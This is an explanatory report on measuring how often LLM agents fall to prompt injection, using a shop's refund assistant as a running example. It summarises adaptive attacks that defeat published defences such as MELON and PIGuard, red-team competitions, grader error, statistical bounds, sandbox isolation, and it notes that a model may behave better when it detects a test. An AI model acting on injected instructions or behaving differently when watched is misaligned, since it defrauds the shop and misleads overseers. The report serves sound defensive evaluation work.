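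The result of an attack test applies to the configuration that was tested. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran their main tests on Google's Gemini models without safety classifiers and with the defences outside the model switched off. That is a sensible way to study a model, but the results don't carry over to a product that has those defences. If the shop ran a test with its order check switched off, it would learn how often the model requests a wrong refund, but not how much money it would lose with the check on.

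*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies an attacker's access as white-box or black-box, and divides black-box access by whether the attacker also sees the probabilities behind each output. The budget limits what attackers can do with their access. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, one kind of attacker does not know the defence and uses a fixed web page, while another may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the page each time.

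Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much it costs to break. The shop has reason to consider that cost, since a supplier is unlikely to rent a cluster of processors to obtain a £100 refund.

The definition of success can halve the measured success rate of attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition where most attacks had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. About half of the attempts that caused the harmful action also met the conditions on the reply, so the published attack success rate for the model is 8.5%.

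A program and a language model graded most of these cases. The program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, and the language model scored the reply from 0 to 10. The organisers took the pass mark of 7 from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. The same sort of text can fool both a language model grader and the system under test, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

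### Attack success rate

Written out, the attack success rate is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = attacks that the grader judges successful ÷ attacks attempted

It is difficult to decide what counts as one attack. Suppose that, before any rewriting, 12 of the shop's 200 scripted conversations end in a wrong payment, a rate of 6% per conversation. If those 12 payments came from three of the ten planted instructions, 30% of the instructions worked at least once. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives only "the attack success rate" could mean either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that definitions in published studies are often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

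### Testers, scanners and competitions

The longest published account of manual testing comes from Microsoft, which formed its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The team starts from a possible real-world harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it. Its testers also pose as users with no hostile intent, such as a person in distress talking to a chatbot, because a system that harms ordinary users by accident is probably worse than one that harms only those who try to break it.

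Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as attacks that require heavy computation and access to the model's internals. Sometimes the weak point was in the software around the model. In one video-processing application, the team found an outdated component through which an attacker could reach internal resources. Testing with prompts alone would have missed this flaw.

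*Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (Kroll, 2026) describes a case that resembles the shop's. Kroll, a consultancy that sells such tests, examined a retailer's application that checks a customer's receipt, pays the refund if everything matches and sends anomalies to staff. The testers got the application to immediately approve a refund that should have gone to manual review. The case is evidence that such an attack can work, but not of how often it does, because Kroll doesn't report how many attempts the testers made.

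Scanners such as Garak and PyRIT automate much of this work by sending large numbers of prompts to a system and scoring the replies. PyRIT, which Microsoft built and released as open source, includes sets of prompts, tools that rewrite them, strategies for longer conversations and automated graders. Scanners can repeat a prompt many times, which matters because the same input can produce different outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that automated graders work well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team relied on specialists.

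The shop could run a scanner overnight whenever the provider changes the model. The scanner would not account for staff being allowed to grant a goodwill refund on day 31 unless somebody had written that rule into the grader.

Open competitions bring in many more attackers. The organisers publish a set of scenarios, let anyone attack the models and pay for attacks that succeed. Gray Swan, a security company, ran two of the largest competitions on agents, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the second.

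| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Meaning of success | The agent breaks a stated policy | The agent takes a harmful action, in most scenarios without revealing it |

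In the competition Zou and colleagues describe, participants got every model to commit every type of violation. Attacks hidden in data that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. This is a reason for the shop to test the suppliers' pages before the chat window. Zou and colleagues then replayed a selection of the best attacks. One try per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten tries succeeded in nearly all of them for most models. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

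In the successor competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can achieve, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. "Upper bound" is too strong, because a more skilled or more persistent attacker with the same information could do better.

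Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agent software in production use. Other public exercises have sought a wide range of participants more than skilled ones. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US pilot by the non-profit Humane Intelligence that was open to all residents, and a Singaporean exercise on cultural bias across nine countries. Such participants might notice an insult in their own language that a security specialist would miss.

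### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence, watches what happens and changes the attack. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to do what its maker forbids. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised most of the rates above 90%.

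Several kinds of defence failed. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against it as rarely as 1% of the time, but an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search. PIGuard, a separate model that screens inputs, did better but still let through 71% of attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. It failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its full design.

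Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. The comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Even so, the automated search missed successful attacks in the other 31%, so a clean result from such a search does not rule them out.

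By autumn 2026 the position had partly reversed. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell to fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition. They then built a stronger automated attacker, a group of 16 agents that share notes on what has worked. It had 320 tries at each of 100 invented scenarios, and a try succeeded if the model made a specified tool call that had nothing to do with the user's request. The results for Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, depended heavily on the attacker:

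| Model running the attack | Tries per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three earlier Gemini Flash models | 150 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |

A tester with only the earlier models would have reported a perfect score for a system that a stronger attacker could break in a third of scenarios. The actions in these scenarios were mostly harmless, and a model might have refused a request to steal or delete something.

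In a smaller trial, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. In the main experiment, the same model without those defences had resisted only 1%. The smaller trial used a different attacker, different scenarios and at most 25 tries, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the defences.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, describes an attempt to run a published adaptive attack against several models and defences. In most combinations, the attack never had a success to learn from. The paper therefore limits its claims to fixed attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Many test reports would be more accurate if they followed this rule.

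*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive configurations for guarding secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result also supports using the shop's order check rather than a stricter system prompt.

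### Why two rates may not be comparable

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again and found that adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time, compared with 71% to 96% in Nasr and colleagues' work. The defences had not improved in between, but the later study used a small model, Qwen3-4B, different attacks and only 40 test cases. Those 40 came from cases classed as vulnerable, while fixed attacks were measured on 420 cases, so the study's comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks cannot separate the effect of the attacker from the effect of the selection.

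According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately.

Their main example of a broken first condition is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The new method produced 392 responses to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the grader, while the rival method produced only one response. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the new method could have scored higher simply because it had more tries.

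Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much persistence can achieve. They took 160 requests from a study that had compared 17 jailbreak methods and sent them, without a jailbreak, to one of the safest models in that study. The original study had reported success on 31% of the requests with one try each. With 50 tries each, at a setting that makes the model's output more random, 83% succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% under a slightly different grader, and most had scored below 60%.

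One competition can produce the same confusion. Dividing the successes that Zou and colleagues report by the attempts gives about 3.4%, but their overall rate is 12.7%, because they define it by user session and not by attempt. Dziemian and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.5 include three figures that a company could quote:

| What the figure counts | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of all attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
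| Successes when the organisers replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35.1% |

The 0.5% figure includes beginners' efforts and abandoned ideas. The 35.1% figure is closer to what a determined group can achieve, although it doesn't show how much work each success took.

Even when two tests count the same thing, the attack set may be a poor sample of what it is meant to represent. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to violate the policies of AI companies. The ten requests in the political activity category had produced some of the highest success rates in the original study. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten with OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule, so a model that answered all ten would have looked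 dangerous mostly for answering requests that did not clearly break the policy.

Errors by the grader can also create a difference between systems that are equally safe. Let *p* be the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the test will report:

measured rate = *h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

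Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. The grader reports a rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if it recognises 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but recognises 90% and miscounts 30% on the second. Error rates also differed between models in a study they cite, where graders often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers publish the grader's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

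A ranking of models is of little use to the shop if its compilers used different tools, prompts and definitions of harm. The shop can learn more by running its own 200 conversations before and after a change to the system prompt, with the same attacks, number of tries and grader each time. If the attackers adapt, they should get the same chance to do so in both runs, since attacks tuned against the old prompt may fail against the new one even if the new prompt is no safer.

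### Red teaming as display

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises that companies and others had made public, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what should be reported afterwards. They argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI safety comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

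Their case studies partly support the charge. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour testers found. Recruits from the general public had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers could have fixed the problems instead, but the reports often gave too little detail to tell whether they had.

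Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote partly in reply to this kind of scepticism. They agree that red teaming cannot certify a system as safe, but say that a person exploring a new product can discover harms nobody had listed, whereas a benchmark measures only harms already defined. Repeated rounds of attack and repair also raise the cost of breaking a system, ideally above what an attacker could gain. Feffer and colleagues concede much of this, noting that in all six of their cases red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

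The criticism therefore applies more to the press releases than to the practice itself. Microsoft's own review counts operations and products and describes five cases in detail, but it does not report how many weaknesses the team found or how many the product teams repaired. Readers can learn from it how to test, but not whether Microsoft's products became safer. The competitions have since partly met the demand for disclosure. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment, counts and grading rules, but withheld most of the attacks because they could be misused.

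Feffer and colleagues also drew up a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise, and it is just as useful to someone reading the results. The questions cover which version of the system the team attacked and with which safeguards, whether the team's resources resembled a real adversary's, who will see the report, and who is responsible for the repairs. If the shop hires a consultancy, a certificate that answers none of these questions will be of very little use.

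### Keeping the test away from everyone else

In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of their models had reached real organisations. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also began in an evaluation. Testing an agent is riskier than testing a chatbot because an agent with tools and a working outside connection can do real damage while its testers believe the test is isolated.

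The safest tests give the agent nothing real to act on. Zou and colleagues gave their agents simulated tools. Dziemian and colleagues used prepared or simulated tool results in the scenarios where agents called tools, and built small websites for the agents that operate a screen. Kurakin and colleagues only needed to see which tool call the model produced next, and they chose mostly harmless calls as targets. These tests are less realistic, however. A simulated refund tool cannot show whether the shop's real order check works, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that the setting is artificial. Tests on production software are more realistic, but the agent's actions can do real harm.

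The shop's test copy of the assistant should run the real application code, with invented customers, a dummy payment account and passwords that work nowhere else. It has to reach the provider's endpoint, but the network should block every other outside address. Telling the agent to stay inside the test environment does not enforce isolation, just as a line in the system prompt does not enforce a refund cap. Before the first attack, someone should confirm that the copy cannot reach the live order database or an outside website by trying both. Testers should also check any web and email addresses they make up, since these may belong to somebody.

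Isolation can fail, so the specification must also list which systems the testers may attack, which actions they may take and when they must stop. The shop can authorise attacks on its own application and its own copy of the store, but not on the provider's servers or a supplier's website, even if the agent finds a way in. A tester should watch outgoing connections during the run, be able to cut them, and end the test at the first contact with any system the specification doesn't list. The shop should keep the logs from the run for longer than its usual 30 days, because an outside organisation may take longer than that to notice that the test reached its systems.

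## What test counts say about failure rates

Suppose the testers run 300 conversations on the isolated copy and the assistant makes no wrong payments. The shop wants to know how many to expect among 20,000 real conversations a day. This result makes a high failure rate implausible, but the upper limit it supports on the rate depends on how the testers chose the conversations, how similar the conversations were and how reliably the grader judged them.

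### No failures in 300 conversations

If the assistant fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 300 test conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99%, or about 200 failures a day in a deployment that handles about 20,000 conversations a day. The true rate could still be higher, but a higher rate would produce no failures in 300 conversations less than one time in 20.

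An assistant that makes a wrong payment in one conversation in 1,000, or 20 a day, still has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests. To lower the limit to one wrong payment a day, the testers would need about 60,000 conversations without a failure, which is three days of the shop's traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight published test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Passing every prompt in that suite gives a limit of 0.14%, which is still nearly 30 conversations a day at the shop.

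The formula also assumes that the 300 conversations are a random sample of the traffic the limit will apply to, that the grader misses no failures and that the system stays the same after the test. The shop could come close to a random sample by drawing conversations at random from its logs and replaying the customers' messages. The match would be imperfect because each customer's later messages responded to the assistant's original replies, and the assistant may reply differently in the replay.

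Testers write attack prompts to provoke a particular failure, so these prompts are not a sample of this kind. Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of text similarity, the attack prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show whether the attack prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

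Dividing the traffic into two parts shows what a clean attack test is worth:

overall failure rate = share of attacks × failure rate under attack + share of ordinary conversations × failure rate in ordinary conversations

If 20 of the day's 20,000 conversations are attacks like those in the test, 300 attack tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.2 failures a day among those 20 conversations. They give no upper bound for the other 19,980, where the assistant could tell one customer in ten the wrong returns period even if it resisted every attack.

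Published zeros are often harder to interpret than the shop's. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can go into the formula as the number of independent trials. If a developer reports 0% without a denominator, it may have rounded down a small nonzero rate.

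### Failures that come in groups

When some tests do fail, the result needs an interval with a lower and an upper end. Wilson's formula works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near zero:

interval = [*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed rate, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the 12 wrong payments in the shop's 200 conversations with planted instructions, the interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%.

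This formula also assumes independence, but three of the ten instructions, each used 20 times, caused all the wrong payments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for such data. In simplified form it is:

standard error = √(sum over groups of (failures in the group − failures expected at the overall rate)²) ÷ *n*

If each of the three instructions caused four payments, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if the shop ignores the groups. The interval runs from about 0.3% to 11.7%. It is probably still too narrow, because the formula is reliable only with more than ten groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

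Near-duplicate prompts cause the same trouble when nothing fails. Suppose the 300 clean conversations came from 30 templates with ten variants each, and the variants changed only the product or the customer's name. An assistant that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the other nine. The intra-group correlation, *ρ*, measures how strongly the results within a template go together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With *m* variants per template, the usual correction is:

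effective sample = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

| Correlation within a template | Effective sample | 95% upper limit | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 1,070 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |

The middle row is approximate because it puts the effective sample into the zero-failure formula. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, since the correction describes the variance of a rate. A beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from template to template, gives a limit of about 3.4% for the same correlation, or 680 conversations a day. Both limits are several times the 1% the shop would report if it counted 300 separate tests.

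The shop also needs a value for the correlation. It can't estimate one from a run without failures, because every result is the same. The testers could estimate the correlation from an earlier run in which some conversations failed, or assume a high value to be safe.

Running the same prompt many times doesn't replace writing new ones. According to Miller, repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not in the testers' choice of questions. In his example, repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance.

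Sampling several responses to each prompt can also obscure what a published rate measures. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval is 0.3% to 3.1% of prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

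### Repeated attempts

The advantage of extra tries, which distorted the jailbreak comparisons, follows a simple formula if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A limit on requests per customer therefore reduces the risk even if it doesn't make the model more resistant.

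The formula requires the same *p* on every attempt, so using an average over different attacks can mislead. Suppose half the planted instructions never work and the other half work 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries with each instruction, only about 43% of the instructions will have succeeded at least once. If one instruction in 100 always works and the rest never do, the share that succeed at least once stays at 1% however often the testers repeat them.

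*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how an attack's chance of success varies between requests. It uses 100 tries per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000 tries, with much smaller errors than a simpler baseline. In one comparison, the attack that did worse on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by single tries can misidentify the greater threat.

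None of this applies directly to an adaptive attack. Its attempts depend on one another, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the same method usually works on unsafe systems and seldom on acceptable ones. It multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by:

(1 − success rate against unsafe systems) ÷ (1 − success rate against acceptable systems)

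In Kaur's illustration, when a method with success rates of 90% and 10% fails, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were. With rates of 90% and 85%, they fall only to two-thirds. The shop could estimate the first rate by asking the testers to attack a version of the assistant that the shop knows is vulnerable. Without such a trial, it can't tell whether an attack failed because the assistant is resistant or because the tester is weak.

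### Correcting for the grader

Solving the grader equation from the previous section for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong replies that the grader marks wrong, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. Suppose a language model grades 1,000 replies to difficult questions about returns and marks 15% of them wrong. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the corrected failure rate is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 11.8%. About 118 replies are therefore wrong, and the grader marks 106 of them wrong, along with 44 good replies.

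The correction assumes that the shop knows both error rates and that they are the same in the test as in the sample used to measure them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. If the shop measured the error rates on 100 bad and 100 good replies labelled by staff, this method gives a range of about 5% to 16%. Treating the error rates as exact would give 9% to 14%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity, because there are many more good replies to misjudge. Labelling more good replies would therefore narrow the range more than labelling the same number of extra bad ones.

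Real calibration samples can be about this small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of review comments. The model agreed with people on 61 of the 70 pairs they had judged similar and 91 of the 94 they had judged different.

The correction stops working when the grader is poor or failures are rare. As the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and small errors in either value change the corrected rate greatly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes this problem. If the assistant misstated the returns period in one conversation in 500, a grader with 95% specificity would report a rate of about 5%, and nearly all the failures it flagged would be false positives.

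An observed rate of zero can be even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a food and drink ordering assistant from the researchers' own firm. The automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The correction formula cannot recover those defects, because it turns an observed rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less.

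The language model that graded the conversations noted suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220, but the pass-or-fail check did not use its notes or scores. A conversation failed only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many difficult conversations, and a single analyst reviewed the batch of 100, so the defect count is not a failure rate for ordinary customers. It is still a reason for the shop to give its grader some conversations with known errors and check whether they appear in the final report.

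### A fall from 80% to 15%

Reports of successful countermeasures raise most of these problems together. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) present a framework that is separate from Mauri and Damiani's framework of the same name. They tested it on a chatbot that answered questions about an invented company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot used Llama-3-8b, a small and fairly old model, and ran in a sandbox.

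The researchers wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times. Two reviewers judged the 150 responses and settled disagreements by discussion. After the researchers removed markup from retrieved documents and placed markers around the retrieved text to separate it from instructions, the reported attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

The paper gives no intervals, but Wilson's formula can supply them:

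| Counting method | 95% interval before | 95% interval after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts | 67% to 89% | 8% to 27% |
| 150 responses, treated as independent | 73% to 86% | 10% to 22% |

The first row is safer, because three runs of one prompt are likely to have similar results. The percentages must also have been rounded, because 15% of the 30 responses in a category is 4.5. Even so, the intervals before and after are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall.

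More seriously, the improvement may not extend beyond these 50 prompts. The researchers chose their countermeasures after seeing which attacks worked, and since the paper describes only one set of prompts, they apparently measured the result with the same attacks. A countermeasure can work against the attacks it was designed to stop and still fail against new ones, and the intervals don't account for that possibility.

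The success rate of direct jailbreaks fell from 70% to 10%, about as much as the rate for attacks hidden in documents. This is also hard to explain, because both countermeasures concern retrieved text. The new system prompt may have made the model more cautious in general, or something else may have changed between the rounds. The paper doesn't discuss this or say whether the reviewers knew which version had produced each response. The case study is evidence of a large fall on one set of prompts in one sandbox, but it doesn't establish that 15% of new attacks would succeed.

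*STRIDE-AI* is not alone in using one test set for two purposes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) derives lower limits on the real improvement when developers use the same benchmark to choose a change and measure its effect. More simply, the shop could write 20 planted instructions, use ten to design a fix and keep the other ten from the people designing it. Once the fix is final, the testers would run the second ten against both the old and the new version.

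Running the same prompts on both versions also makes the comparison more precise. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each prompt, because a prompt that is difficult for one version is often difficult for the other. In his example, this reduces the variance by a third. Detecting an improvement can still take far more tests than setting an upper limit. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 separate prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 prompts without a failure are enough to set an upper limit of 1%.

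### Failures too rare to appear in a test

For failures that no affordable test will catch, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose extrapolating from near misses. A query that produced a safe reply may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a test set, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many replies.
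2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the rarer queries that a larger deployment would encounter.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three forms, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form.

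At the shop, suppose that one customer message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of leading to a wrong refund request, and that one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

| Rarity of the message | Chance of a wrong refund request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| One in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| One in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
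| One in 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

With one message per conversation, the shop would receive a message of the last kind about once every five days. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the second measurement were 0.5% instead of 1%, the last figure would fall from 12.9% to 4.4%. Jones and colleagues use ten points instead of two, but they acknowledge their forecasts also depend on which queries are in the test set. The shop would need thousands of replies per message to measure such small chances by sampling.

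Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating large sets of queries, making forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them and comparing those with results on up to 90,000. In the main experiments, the queries asked Claude models, since superseded, for instructions for making dangerous substances. The method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method based on a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

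Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but narrower than the harm itself. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled replies and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A sale that brings in new customers or an attacker who learns from each reply could break that assumption. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and the forecasts have no error bars. The shop could use the method to decide which messages to investigate first, but a forecast of "one wrong refund a month" would be too uncertain to put in a budget.

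Later methods try to estimate small probabilities directly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished replies that look likely to end in the failure. The method relies on the model's internal representations, which the shop can't see through an API. Another approach searches for inputs that trigger the failure, but for the rarest failures it often finds none and gives an estimate of zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

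All these methods need someone to name the failure in advance. For failures missing from the shop's threat model, staff can estimate the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of failure. A standard estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations examined. If staff read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found six kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate would be 0.2%, or 40 conversations a day.

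*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this chance that remains valid when testers check it repeatedly as results come in. Its trial used 4,961 recorded sessions whose failures the researchers had already classified, so they could compare the limit with the true value. The shop would have to classify its own failures, and the estimate would depend on how finely it did so. The estimate would be much higher if staff treated every wrong date as a new kind of failure than if they grouped all wrong dates together.

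## Whether the system tested is the system in use

All these estimates describe the copy of the assistant that the testers ran. They apply to customers only if the live assistant behaves the same way, and it may not, even if the shop copied its own code exactly. The model can answer the same request in different ways. The provider can change the model or replace it with another. A public chatbot can use the same model with different instructions and filters, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it does with customers.

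### The same request, different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the pick. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then:

probability at temperature *T* = *p*^(1/*T*) ÷ sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all tokens

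Suppose the assistant is about to state the returns period. At temperature 1, it would write "30" with probability 90% and "60", the wrong answer, with probability 10%. The probability of the wrong answer falls to about 1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 25% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the customer should always read "30". If the shop tested at temperature zero but ran the live assistant at 1, its tests would never show an error that one in ten customers receives.

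Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical replies either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which a Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

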